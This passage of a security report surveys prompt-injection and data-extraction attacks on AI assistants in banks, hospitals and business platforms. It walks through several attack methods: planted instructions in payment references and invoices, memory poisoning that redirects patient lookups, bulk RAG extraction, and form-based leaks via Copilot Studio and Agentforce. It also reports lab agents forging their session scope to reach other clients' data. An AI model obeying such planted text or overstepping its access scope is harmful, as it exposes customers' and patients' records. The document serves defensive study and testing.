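The inner query runs first, so the model's part of the query can use only rows 1, 3 and 6. If Ana gets the model to treat her as Ben, she still gets a total of her own transactions. Rewriting the query took an average of 1.87 milliseconds. The rewriting is reliable only if the program detects every way a query can refer to a table and developers list every table that needs protection. Pedro and colleagues left proving its soundness to later work. Row-level security applies the same kind of condition inside the database.

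Another defence loaded the user's own data into the prompt before the conversation, so the model did not need to query the database for it. This also blocked the read attacks and added 0.7 milliseconds, but years of transactions may not fit in a prompt. The fourth defence used a second model to check query results for planted instructions. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, and an attacker could try to mislead the second model as well.

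### Newer models and later tests

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models, though it uses different attacks. It tested assistants that analyse databases by writing queries and code. The tests of DB-GPT, an open-source assistant, were a laboratory experiment with four models. The attacks on two live commercial services, Databricks Genie and BigQuery's conversational agent, were demonstrations in May 2026 using benchmark data.

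In one attack, the researchers planted false statements about a user's identity or access rights in the data. In another, they planted SQL in database fields to see whether the model would copy it into its own queries.

| System | False claims of access | Planted SQL |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 44% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 16% | 48% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 24% |
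| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 24% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 0% |
| BigQuery | 0% | 24% |

These models rejected false claims far more often than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, but the results are only roughly comparable because the attacker typed the claim in the earlier experiment, whereas here the model found it in the data. Wang and colleagues also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even if it exposed no other user's record. They ran 25 cases of each attack, so an attack that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of several per cent.

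*OMNI-LEAK* (2026), another laboratory experiment, measured how many queries an attacker would need on average before an assistant with database access leaked data. With GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, the averages ranged from four to nine. If the attempts are independent, the success rate is 11% to 25% per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most robust model in the study. In systems that combined the two models, leaks were much rarer when Claude wrote the database queries and GPT-4.1 mini coordinated than when the roles were reversed.

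Security testers have also continued to find the design in use. About a month after Blueinfy's article, the Cloud Security Alliance republished *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, Pandya's (2024) account of an anonymised penetration test. The chatbot ran SQL as "postgres", PostgreSQL's default administrator account. Pandya retrieved ten rows from a table of people as proof and later found that he could read files on the server. An undated test in Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* obtained only a database's structure, by attaching the request for it to an ordinary question.

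Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes an anonymised penetration test of a development version of a chatbot that a client had left exposed on the internet. The tester spent an hour on prompt injection, including requests in Spanish and in encoded text, and the chatbot refused every time. But it explained that it wrote SQL queries for other programs to run, and it listed the tables they could reach. When the tester asked for an entire customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and offered the first 100 entries, which turned out to be real, sensitive customer data. The client took the system offline the same day.

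The site had automatically logged the tester in as an administrator, so the case does not show how the chatbot would have treated an ordinary customer. Even so, an hour of successful refusals is weak evidence that the records are safe. Black Lantern Security reports that the chatbot released the data by doing what its developers had built it to do.

In a laboratory experiment for the security company Trend Micro, Park showed how a written restriction can fail in such a system. He built an assistant called Pandora on a sample database containing customer records and restricted employee data. Direct requests for the employee records failed, but when he supplied invented questions and answers that associated his user's name with the restricted tables, the model treated those tables as belonging to that user. Park does not give a success rate.

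Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model in such attacks usually passes the attacker's influence to an existing weakness elsewhere in the application. They ran no new SQL tests and rely on the 2023 experiment for this case. Their view fits the evidence from both periods. Better models refuse more often, but a refusal leaves the excessive database access in place for the next request.

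### Where query templates help

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists parameterised queries, the usual defence against ordinary SQL injection, among the countermeasures for these assistants. For Ana's bank, the fixed template might be:

`SELECT date, payee, amount FROM transactions WHERE customer_id = ? AND date >= ?`

The question marks in the query are placeholders for values. If a visitor enters SQL as the date, the database treats it as an invalid date.

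In a text-to-SQL assistant, the model writes the query template instead of the programmer. There may be no malicious fragment to confine to a parameter, because the harmful query is already complete, valid SQL. Binding 101 to `customer_id = ?` does not help if the model has omitted that condition or added an OR after it.

Templates do help if the model only chooses among them and fills in values. For Ana's question about trains, it could pick a template for spending by payee and fill in "railway" and two dates. The application would add 101 from her login. At worst, the model would choose the wrong template or dates, and Ana would see the wrong part of her own account. The drawback is that the assistant can answer only questions that its templates cover.

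Applications still need to pass values to the database as query parameters. The security company Snyk showed why with a financial-assistant chatbot that it built for a laboratory demonstration. The application's code handled the model's output insecurely, and an attacker could get the model to produce an ordinary SQL injection. Parameterised queries are the right fix for that fault.

If the model fills in the customer number, it cannot change the structure of the query, but it can enter the wrong number, such as 102 instead of 101. The application can check the number against the login, which stops Ana, who may see only one customer's records, from seeing Ben's. The check is less effective for a bank adviser with access to 200 customers' records. A misleading instruction in one customer's file could make the model request another customer's file, and the check would pass because the adviser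 may see both.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe this exposure formally. Let E(p) be the set of customers whose records user p may access. When the model chooses the customer, a successful injection can reach:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

For Ana this is three rows. For the adviser it is the records of all 200 customers, even if the conversation concerns only one.

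The researchers ran 373 laboratory trials with eight model configurations on a service that many client businesses share. In one design, the model named the client whose data it was requesting, and the service correctly checked that the user had access. In 41 trials, the researchers gave the models a plausible reason to look beyond the client they were working for. The models tried to do so in 26 of these trials, and the service supplied the data each time.

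Baig and colleagues then removed the client's number from the requests a model could make, so that no request could name another client. But the system stored the scope, the record of whose data the session covered, where the models could change it, and in 12 of 56 trials they forged it to get around the restriction. The researchers therefore recommend taking the scope from a digitally signed login credential that the model cannot alter.

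### When an account number is enough

All these protections assume that the application knows who is asking. An unverified forum post from 2026 describes a billing bot that returned account histories to anyone with an account number. The post is weaker evidence than even an anonymised penetration test.

If the account is accurate, the bot lacked authentication, the step that establishes a user's identity, so an attacker would not have needed prompt injection. Ana could type Ben's account number and see his history, even if a correctly built query template limited the results to the account number entered. In Blueinfy's test, by contrast, the application had identified the logged-in customer, and the failure came later, when the model wrote the query.

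An application can also identify the user correctly but fail to check the account number in a request. Praetorian's *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter*, an anonymised account of a penetration test, describes an internal assistant that returned summaries of other people's conversations, including personal information, for each account number the testers tried. The developers had added defences against disclosing conversation histories, but the application did not check whether the user had a right to the account. Praetorian notes that testing for prompt injection would not have revealed the fault.

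## Questions that extract records from shared document stores and assistant memory

A similarity search, like a database query, can return other customers' records unless the developers restrict it. If a bank puts every customer's letters, call notes and complaints into one vector store, Ana can try to read other customers' records through direct injection.

Her question must make the retriever select Ben's passages and then make the model copy them into its answer.

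### Measuring the two steps

Suppose a store holds N passages. Let R be the set of different passages that an attacker's questions cause the system to retrieve, and let X be the set that the model reproduces in its replies. Three measures follow:

- retrieved share = |R| / N
- reproduction rate = |X| / |R|
- extracted share = |X| / N, which is the product of the other two

The first two measures correspond to the two factors in the earlier formula for a leak, so they show whether a defence works on the search or on the model. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) also distinguish retrieval success from extraction in *SoK*, their review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems. They consider the distinction critical for tracing how an attack spreads through a system.

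Researchers also have to decide what counts as a copy. A common test is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If the limit is 10% of a passage's length, a reply with corrected spelling counts as a copy, but a short summary does not. The summary could still reveal that Ben is behind on his mortgage, so a low copying score does not mean his information is safe.

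### Bulk extraction from a store of medical conversations

*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps together in a laboratory experiment. The attacker is an ordinary user who can type anything and read the replies but cannot add or change documents. The attacker does not know which model writes the answers, what the operator's instructions are, how the search works or what the store contains.

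The researchers built two stores of 1,000 entries each. One held patient-doctor conversations from the HealthcareMagic-101 collection, and the other held emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company. The system retrieved ten entries per question, so an attacker would need at least 100 questions to see a whole store. In the main tests, the operator's instructions prohibited the model from disclosing retrieved text.

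Each attacking question had two parts. The first was an instruction to copy out the supplied text. One model proposed wordings for this instruction and another scored the replies until a wording worked, which took fewer than 16 trial questions on average against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second part was ordinary prose included only to steer the search. The attacker started with random passages from public sources such as Wikipedia. Once a reply revealed a record, a small model blended that record with unrelated text to make the next steering passage. Similar texts lie close together in a vector store, so a record about back pain tends to lead to others about back pain. When new records stopped appearing, the attacker went back to random passages.

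The table shows the share of each store extracted despite the operator's prohibition.

| Model | Medical, 100 questions | Medical, 300 questions | Emails, 100 questions | Emails, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% | 19.9% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% | 18.1% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% | 20.4% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% | 18.6% | 36.2% |

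The attack extracted nothing from the same models when the researchers disconnected the store, so the text came from the store, not the models' training. Removing the prohibition made little difference to this attack. Claude, for example, leaked 36.5% of the medical store without the prohibition, compared with 34.0% with it.

Five older or adapted attacks extracted nothing from Claude or GPT-4o mini while the prohibition was in place. A bank that tested its assistant only with those attacks could have concluded that a written rule was enough. Without the prohibition, Claude's refusal rates for the older attacks on the medical store ranged from 0% to 45%, and one of these attacks extracted 26.1% of the emails. These results do not support the claim by He and colleagues that Claude refused nearly all the older attacks even without the prohibition.

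Further runs with GPT-4o mini measured how much each part of the question contributed. When the question was a plain request to copy the text, the model refused every time, so the attacker got nothing. With the improved wording and random steering text, the attacker extracted 32.5% of the medical store. Adaptive steering raised this to 54.2%, compared with 45.7% in the main test.

Steering matters because a similarity search keeps returning some of the same passages. If each question instead retrieved k passages at random, the expected share seen after q questions would be approximately:

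1 − e^(−kq/N)

With k = 10 and N = 1,000, that is 63% after 100 questions and 95% after 300. Random steering text reached only 20.8% and 32.5%. Refusals and imperfect copies explain some of the shortfall, but the model refused only 7% of those questions, so repeated passages probably explain most of it.

These percentages would not carry over to a large bank. At ten passages per question, 300 questions can reveal at most 3,000 passages, which is 0.015% of a store of 20 million. The number of people affected could still be large, because even in the small store the attack obtained up to 494 records, or about 1.6 new ones per question, and a larger store would have more unseen passages near each one found. The experiment measured bulk extraction, not a search for one person. Someone looking for Ben's records could put his name and town in the steering text, although this would be less likely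 to find passages that the indexing program had separated from his name.

All four models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, as they do in other tests of prompt injection, but He and colleagues report no tests of them. The retrieval step would work the same way with any model.

In two cases cited by He and colleagues, extraction also worked on live systems. Both involved custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build and supply with their own files. In one, researchers obtained stored text from 25 custom GPTs with no more than two questions each. In the other, researchers found leaks in 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs, exposing 3,645 files that included a bank's internal audit records. Every user of a custom GPT draws on the same uploaded files, so these cases resemble the shared store in the experiment more than a bank assistant that separates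 its customers' records.

### Defences that leave the store shared

He and colleagues tried several defences, mostly on the medical store, while still letting every question search all the records.

| Defence | Result against the attack | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore passages too distant from the question | 24.6% extracted after 100 questions | The limit discarded about half of the relevant passages |
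| Mix in public encyclopedia text | Share after 300 questions fell from 44.2% to 33.5% as the public text increased | Not measured |
| Rephrase passages before the model reads them | Share fell from 45.5% to 36.7% | Answers beat the originals in 37% of comparisons |
| Summarise passages before the model reads them | Share fell from 45.5% to zero | Answers beat the originals in 20% of comparisons |
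| Screen questions with an injection detector | Detected the attack wordings for two of the four models | Flagged 96.1% of complex but harmless prompts |
| Block replies that resemble retrieved text | Detected nothing after the attacker asked for altered spacing | Strict settings can block legitimate quotations |

In the rephrasing and summarising tests, a score of 50% would mean that the altered passages produced answers as good as those from the originals. Summarising appears to stop the leak only because the test counts near-exact copies, but the extracted summaries scored 0.911 for similarity of meaning to the original records, on a scale where identical text scores 1. Rewording a record would do little to protect a patient whose diagnosis remained in the summary.

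Four versions of the operator's prohibition also made almost no difference. Two other detectors, one of them the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the attack conversations in the main tests. This weakens the case for locking an account after several suspicious messages, because the software must first recognise a message as suspicious.

The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of filtering before retrieval, so that the search covers only records the user may see. Researchers often recommend this kind of access control but seldom test it. Bodea and colleagues scored each proposed protection from 0 to 1 for attention and for maturity, with maturity based on whether papers published code, used several datasets and discussed deployment costs. Access control for vector stores scored 0.65 for attention and 0.17 for maturity.

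### Questions stored in assistant memory

Some assistants have a second store, called memory, which holds past questions and the answers or working steps that followed. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves records of similar questions and adds them to the context as worked examples. If a hospital assistant has written a program to find how long one patient stayed in intensive care, it can adapt that program for the next patient.

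Past questions stored in an assistant's memory can be as sensitive as the records. A question about a named patient's methadone dose reveals, even without the answer, that the patient is probably taking methadone. If all staff share one memory, a nurse on another ward can cause the system to retrieve that question without opening the patient's chart.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested this in a laboratory experiment on two assistants, one for medical records and one for online shopping. The medical assistant, EHRAgent, lets clinicians ask questions in ordinary language and writes code to look up the answers. They ran it with GPT-4o and stored 200 questions about MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records, in its memory. For each new question, EHRAgent retrieved the four most similar ones from memory.

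The attacker asked the assistant to output the earlier questions instead of doing its normal task. The request also had to fit what the assistant could do. A shopping assistant that can only search and click cannot print a list, so the attacker had it enter the earlier questions into the shop's search box. An automated generator then varied the wording so that different attempts would retrieve different memories.

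| Result of 30 attacking prompts | Medical assistant | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stored questions | 200 | 200 |
| Different questions retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Different questions extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Retrieved share | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Reproduction rate | 91% | 96% |
| Extracted share | 25% | 13% |

Once a stored question was in the context, the model nearly always output it. Retrieval was the main limit on the attack, and it depended on ordinary design choices, such as the number of stored questions retrieved at a time. The attacker extracted 8 questions from the medical assistant when it retrieved one at a time, 50 when it retrieved four, and 59 when it retrieved five.

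EHRAgent normally compares questions by edit distance. When it compared them by meaning instead, the number of questions the attacker extracted fell from 50 to between 19 and 27, depending on the embedding model. A larger memory leaked more questions but a smaller share of them. The attacker extracted 31 of 50 stored questions (62%) and 59 of 500 (12%).

A hospital could therefore reduce leaks by retrieving fewer examples, though the answers would be somewhat worse. Separating memories by user would reduce leaks more directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants had no such separation and that adding it would limit what an attacker could reach.

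### Planting a false memory about a patient

Shared memory also lets one user influence the answers that others receive. The attacker types a false statement into a question, which is direct injection. If the assistant stores the resulting steps and retrieves them for a colleague, the statement becomes an indirect injection against that colleague.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, developed a method that needs no access to the memory beyond asking questions. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

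1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under B's number.
2. The assistant writes its working steps, beginning with the claim, and looks up B. The system saves the question and the steps.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less of the claim each time. The assistant retrieves its own earlier steps as examples and keeps producing the same link to B.
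4. Eventually the memory contains a normal question about A followed by steps that look up B.
5. When a clinician later asks about A, the system retrieves this entry because the questions are similar. The model follows the example and looks up B.

The researchers tested EHRAgent with GPT-4 in a laboratory experiment. For each of nine pairs of patients in MIMIC-III, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless questions from other users. They then asked 30 new questions about the targeted patient.

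The assistant's steps pointed to the wrong patient in 154 of these 270 tests (57.0%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 43.3% to 76.7%. In a second set of tests, on the intensive-care database eICU, the attack replaced one medication with another in 90.0% of cases. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed, so staff using the assistant for other patients would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

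For these rates, Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant's working steps contained the planted redirection, whether or not the final answer was correct. The 57.0% is therefore how often the assistant set out to use the wrong patient's data, and a clinician might have seen wrong answers less often.

The attack was easier because none of the 50 harmless questions already in memory mentioned the targeted patient, so the planted entries were the only examples about that person. But even unrelated questions weakened the attack on MIMIC-III, where success for three of the pairs fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless questions to 31.1% with 100. Dong and colleagues suggest that harmless entries compete with the planted ones because questions in this database are short and similar across patients. The medication attack stayed above 80%.

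Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient attack with six genuine memories already stored, two of them questions about the targeted patient. They used one pair of patients, 50 versions of the false claim and two smaller models.

| Genuine memories | Attacking questions | Memories retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
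|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. But the difficulty depends on how many genuine memories resemble the next question about the targeted patient, not on the total number of records. A patient admitted an hour ago may have no such memories, however many other patients the memory covers. One pair of patients is also too few to support a general success rate.

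They tested a defence in which a model gave each proposed memory a trust score and only those with high scores were stored. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates it received, including harmless ones, so the assistant stored no new memories. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 and gave every accepted entry a perfect score, but 54 of the 82 contained planted instructions.

Dong and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They asked GPT-4o to flag any question suggesting that one person's data was under another's name, and it caught 131 of 135 attack questions in the patient test. A general request to flag anything risky caught 123 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. The narrow check caught none of the attacks on a shopping assistant, where the questions contained different claims. A hospital could use such a check for patient numbers but would need others for drugs,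 doses and test results.

Later attacks need fewer interactions. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed only one to plant an entry that steered later answers on a chosen topic without affecting other topics. They tested several memory systems and models in the laboratory. EHRAgent stores every question, whereas many newer memory systems select or summarise what they keep. *MemPoison* (2026) presents a single-message attack designed to get past that selection and tests it on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0.

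### Which assumptions hold in a bank or hospital

All these laboratory results assume that the attacker and victims share a store or memory without record-level permissions. None of the experiments used a bank's or hospital's own system, and Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live retrieval systems of any kind. It is therefore uncertain how often these assumptions hold, though some are more plausible than others.

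Banks and hospitals could both plausibly use a shared document store. Banks want one index of product terms and procedures, and sharing it is harmless until someone adds personal data, such as complaint files or call notes. Hospital staff already work from a common record system, and an assistant built on it could easily have a common index too.

The evidence for shared memory is weaker. Sunil and colleagues state that all healthcare staff would share one memory because each person's questions help others, but they cite no hospital that works this way. Dong and colleagues give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example, but that setting lets OpenAI train on conversations. It doesn't retrieve one user's memory to answer another. A bank has little reason to let millions of customers write to one memory, but a hospital department might want its staff to benefit from each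 other's questions.

The assumption that an organisation can most easily change is that there are no record-level permissions. Role-based access control alone would not add them. Blueinfy's anonymised test found a bank chatbot with no effective limit, which could reach every customer's transactions. If the search were effectively limited, Ana could extract only her own passages, however she worded her questions.

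Banks and hospitals can also limit the number of questions, but the attacks need fewer than they might expect. Thirty prompts were enough to recover a quarter of the medical assistant's memory, and a busy nurse could send that many in a shift. At 20 questions a day, the 300-question attack on the document store would take one account 15 days, or 15 accounts one day. Banks and hospitals usually know who is logged in, which may deter staff more than it deters a criminal using a stolen account.

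Record-level permissions give less protection against planted memories. Suppose a nurse is treating both A and B, and a colleague on the same ward has planted the false link between them. The nurse is allowed to see both charts, so every permission check passes and the assistant answers her question about A with B's data. If she were not treating B, a check on the records would block the lookup, and she would get an error instead of the wrong chart. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claimed redirection against a reference database that users cannot change. Ordinary software could also compare the patient number in the nurse's question with the one in the assistant's lookup and block the lookup if they differ.

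## Instructions planted in payments, invoices and customer forms

Record-level permissions can keep Ben's transactions out of the assistant's answers to Ana, but they don't control what other people write into Ana's own records. Anyone who pays her can fill in a payment reference, which the bank stores with her transactions. She is allowed to read it, so the assistant is correct to fetch it. If the reference contains instructions and the model follows them, this is indirect injection, and it happens without failing any access check.

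Neither a role check nor a record-level permission depends on who wrote a record. A bank could add a condition that admits only text written by the bank or the customer, but this would remove the reference from every incoming payment, and customers need references to know what a payment is for.

Payments also make it easy for an attacker to get planted text to the assistant, because when a customer asks for her recent transactions, the assistant retrieves all of them, including one a stranger sent this morning.

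### A two-cent transfer at bunq

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack of this kind on the assistant of bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. They wrote the article for Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI assistants. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the customer €0.02 and put instructions in the description field.
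2. The customer opened the bank's app and asked a routine question, such as a request to see recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetched the transactions, and the attacker's text entered the context with them.
4. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a phishing message, which posed as a request from the bank to confirm her identity again.

The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real payments, so someone who has learned to distrust links in emails has much less reason to distrust it. However, the attacker does not see the payments and gains only if the customer does what the message asks, such as entering her password on a fake page. Vissers and Van hamme do not describe this step, but the remedies they discussed with bunq included limits on outbound links, so the message may have relied on a link.

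The bank's existing guardrails did not stop the attack. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a detector can catch a crude injection with high confidence, but their text contained no familiar phrase and was hard to tell from an ordinary payment description when read by itself. Four months earlier, David C of the NCSC had warned against relying on known phrases.

Blue41 and bunq then checked together that the bank's changes had resolved the problem. The remedies under discussion included giving the model fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions, and watching the assistant for unusual behaviour. The article does not identify which ones bunq adopted. Keeping payment descriptions from the model would close this route, but if bunq only marked them more clearly as data, a differently worded attack might still work.

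This was a demonstration on a live system, but Vissers and Van hamme call it "controlled" and do not say whether they used the version open to customers or a test copy. They give no success rate and do not name the model. Nobody has reported a criminal using the method against bunq.

An undated version of Blue41's article refers to "a leading European bank" instead of naming bunq. Its main picture's caption gives the transfer as €0.01, but its text gives €0.02, as does the version that names the bank. The steps are otherwise the same, so the two versions describe one case, which a reader could easily count twice. On its own, the anonymous version would rank only as an anonymised penetration test.

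bunq does not appear to have published its own account of the flaw. In December 2025, four months before the disclosure, bunq (2025) announced an upgrade of its assistant, Finn, and reported that Finn had answered millions of questions in two years. The details of the attack therefore come only from a company with a monitoring product to sell. Its broader point, that filters on incoming text are not enough, has independent support from the NCSC and from the laboratory experiments on injection detectors.

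Small payments also let an attacker spread repeated attempts across many customers. A bank can lock an account that sends its assistant ten suspicious messages, but here each victim sends one innocent question. Suppose an attacker pays 10,000 customers €0.02 each, for a total of €200, and every one of them asks about recent payments. If the model follows the planted text 1% of the time, about 100 people would see the false message. However, the attacker would need 10,000 account numbers, and a bank would have a good chance of noticing so many tiny payments from one source.

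### Web code in an invoice and a payment reference

*Banking AI XSS* (2026), by the security firm Positive Security, describes a flaw in the assistant of another bank, the firm's own business bank, which it does not name. Planted text could do more than mislead the customer there, because the assistant could both read customer data and act on it, for instance by adding a beneficiary (a saved payee for later transfers).

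The flaw was cross-site scripting (XSS), an old web vulnerability in which a site inserts someone's text into its page code and the visitor's browser runs it with the site's authority. The tester asked the assistant to add a beneficiary whose name was a fragment of web code. When the assistant repeated the name in its reply, the browser ran it. A safeguard blocked the best-known form of the attack, but a less common form ran within two minutes of the tester first using the chatbot.

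The tester then wrote a longer version that loaded a program from an outside server, used the customer's login to request data from the bank, and sent the result out. In the demonstration, the program took only the user's email address. The bank had not set a content security policy, which limits where a page can load code from. Positive Security considered the only remaining barrier to emptying the account to be multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, but it did not test this.

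So far, a customer would have had to paste the code into her own chat. The firm looked for ways an outsider could deliver it instead.

The first was an invoice, a PDF to which the firm added white text on a white background that a person would not notice but the model would read. When the user uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary, the code ran. The hidden text presented the odd name as something that needed verifying, so the model repeated it in full. A blunt command to the AI was more likely to set off the safeguards, which fits bunq's experience.

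The second was a payment reference. In SEPA, the euro payment system, a reference can have at most 140 characters and cannot contain the angle brackets that web code needs. These limits happen to protect ordinary banking pages, where this attack would be very unlikely to work. The firm got around them by disguising the forbidden characters, splitting the code between two payments of one cent each, and having the model reassemble it.

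Both the invoice and payment tests were demonstrations on a live banking system, but the payment test is less complete. Positive Security was using its real account and did not want to send many such payments, so in its video the user's own prompt repeats some of the instructions. The video shows that payment references can supply the code, but it does not show whether an ordinary question would be enough to trigger it. Positive Security states in its summary that a request to list the month's transactions can do so. That is plausible, since a routine question was enough at bunq, but bunq's assistant may use a different model and different safeguards.

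The firm reported the flaw on July 13, 2026, and sent a reminder two days later. The bank replied within minutes and announced a fix two and a half hours after that. A quick retest suggested that the app now always displayed the assistant's replies as plain text, which a browser does not run.

Before it understood the report, the bank classed the flaw as "scoped only to your user", meaning that customers could use it only against themselves. But suppliers and strangers can also put text into a customer's conversation, through invoices and payment references. The bank had considered only whose data the session could reach, which is what an access check tests.

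The fix stops the browser from running planted code. It would not by itself stop the model from following planted instructions, so a false message like the one at bunq would need a separate defence.

During the tests, the bank's system also forwarded one conversation to a human support agent. If the agent's screen displayed the reply in the same unsafe way, the code would have run with an employee's access instead of a customer's. Positive Security did not test this.

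### Public forms and the confused deputy

In the demonstrations at both banks, the planted text could use only the victim's own access. The possible loss is much larger when a stranger's text reaches an assistant that works for an organisation's staff. Such an assistant can become a confused deputy, because it has broad permissions that the stranger lacks. Consider a company that invites enquiries on its website:

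1. A stranger without an account types instructions into the comment box of a form.
2. The company's software stores the form as a new enquiry.
3. An assistant with staff or service-account permissions opens the enquiry to sort or answer it.
4. The model follows the instructions and looks up other customers' records.
5. The assistant's output carries those records to the stranger.

Let s be the stranger and d the assistant, and let E(p) again be the set of customers whose records p may access. E(s) is empty, but a successful injection can reach:

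Reachable(s through d) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(d)

The stranger's permissions do not appear on the right-hand side. The system checks d's role at every step, and it allows each lookup, so role-based access control works as designed.

The fifth step needs an outbound channel, which is any way an assistant's output can carry data to an outsider, such as a link, an image request or an email. Ana can extract Ben's records from a shared store without one because the assistant replies to her directly. A stranger who has filled in a form is not part of the conversation, so they need an outbound channel to receive the data.

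The published findings on this problem concern general business platforms, not products made for banks or hospitals. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets organisations build their own assistants. Salesforce's Agentforce provides assistants that work with customer relationship management (CRM) records, such as contacts, accounts and sales. A bank or health service could use either platform, but none of the cases below involved a bank's or hospital's records.

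*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the clearest example. Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Copilot Studio. Zenity, which specialises in securing such agents, built a simplified replica and connected it to Salesforce. The replica responded to email from any address, as did the original, according to Sharbat.

The attackers first got the replica to email them the names of its files and tools. They then asked for the contents of one file in a message disguised as a correction to the agent's instructions. The agent emailed back the whole file, about ten rows listing staff and the accounts they handled. When the attackers asked for customer accounts from Salesforce, the agent sent dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email. No employee had to open or approve anything.

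The researchers ran the experiment on their own agent, so it does not show that anyone took data from McKinsey's. But the agent ran on Microsoft's live platform, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid Zenity $8,000 and issued a fix about two months after the report. Zenity's original messages then stopped working. Its tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a detector for injected text. Sharbat argues that other wordings would still get through, though he does not demonstrate one.

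Seven months after that fix, another company, Capsule Security, reported a different attack on Copilot Studio. Text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and web pages, could make a connected agent email customer data to an attacker. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covered this finding and a similar one in Salesforce's Agentforce. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Salesforce had fixed their products.

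Capsule called the Copilot Studio flaw ShareLeak. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and confirms that the attacker did not need to log in. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for the flaw as "Not Exploited".

It is less clear how well the fix worked. Claw Times, a news aggregator, says Microsoft's patch did not fully stop data from leaving, but that claim needs better support. The site dates Capsule's report to November 24, 2025 and the patch to January 15, 2026, yet it calls the patch four months old when, by those dates, it was three months old at the time of the April coverage.

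Capsule's findings are demonstrations on live systems, not confirmed breaches. However, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an incident database entry labelled "AI generated", classifies them as an incident with realised harm because the flaws "were exploited in practice". The entry names only Capsule as having found and described the attacks, and Microsoft's status for Copilot Studio contradicts the claim of exploitation.

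Broad permissions can also cause a leak without any planted text. In a laboratory experiment with dummy data, Tenable tested its own Copilot Studio agent. When a tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent returned each customer's card details. Because the tester both made the request and received the data, checking that each reservation belonged to the tester would have been enough to prevent the leak. In the SharePoint case, the agent was allowed to use the records, and no one could tell from its permissions alone that a stranger had prompted the lookup.

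A similar attack may already have caused real harm. Positive Security cites a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, and gives the case as an example of simply asking a bot to send one person's password-reset link to another person's email address. If that is what happened, the bot was a confused deputy, but its instructions came directly from the attacker rather than from a planted record.

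### Three ways out of Agentforce

Three times between 2025 and September 2026, researchers found data leaks that began with text planted in Salesforce's public lead forms. A lead form lets a potential customer leave contact details on a company's website, and the text goes directly into the company's CRM records. Each time, the data left by a different route.

Noma Security found the first leak, ForcedLeak, in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of web addresses that an agent's output may contain, and by securing an expired web domain that an attacker could have taken over. Expired domains are a particular problem for such a list because an address stays trusted after its owner changes.

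The second was PipeLeak, Capsule's April 2026 finding. The agent treated text in the form as a trusted prompt and emailed lead data out. Because the data left by email, a list of permitted web addresses did not cover the route. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email.

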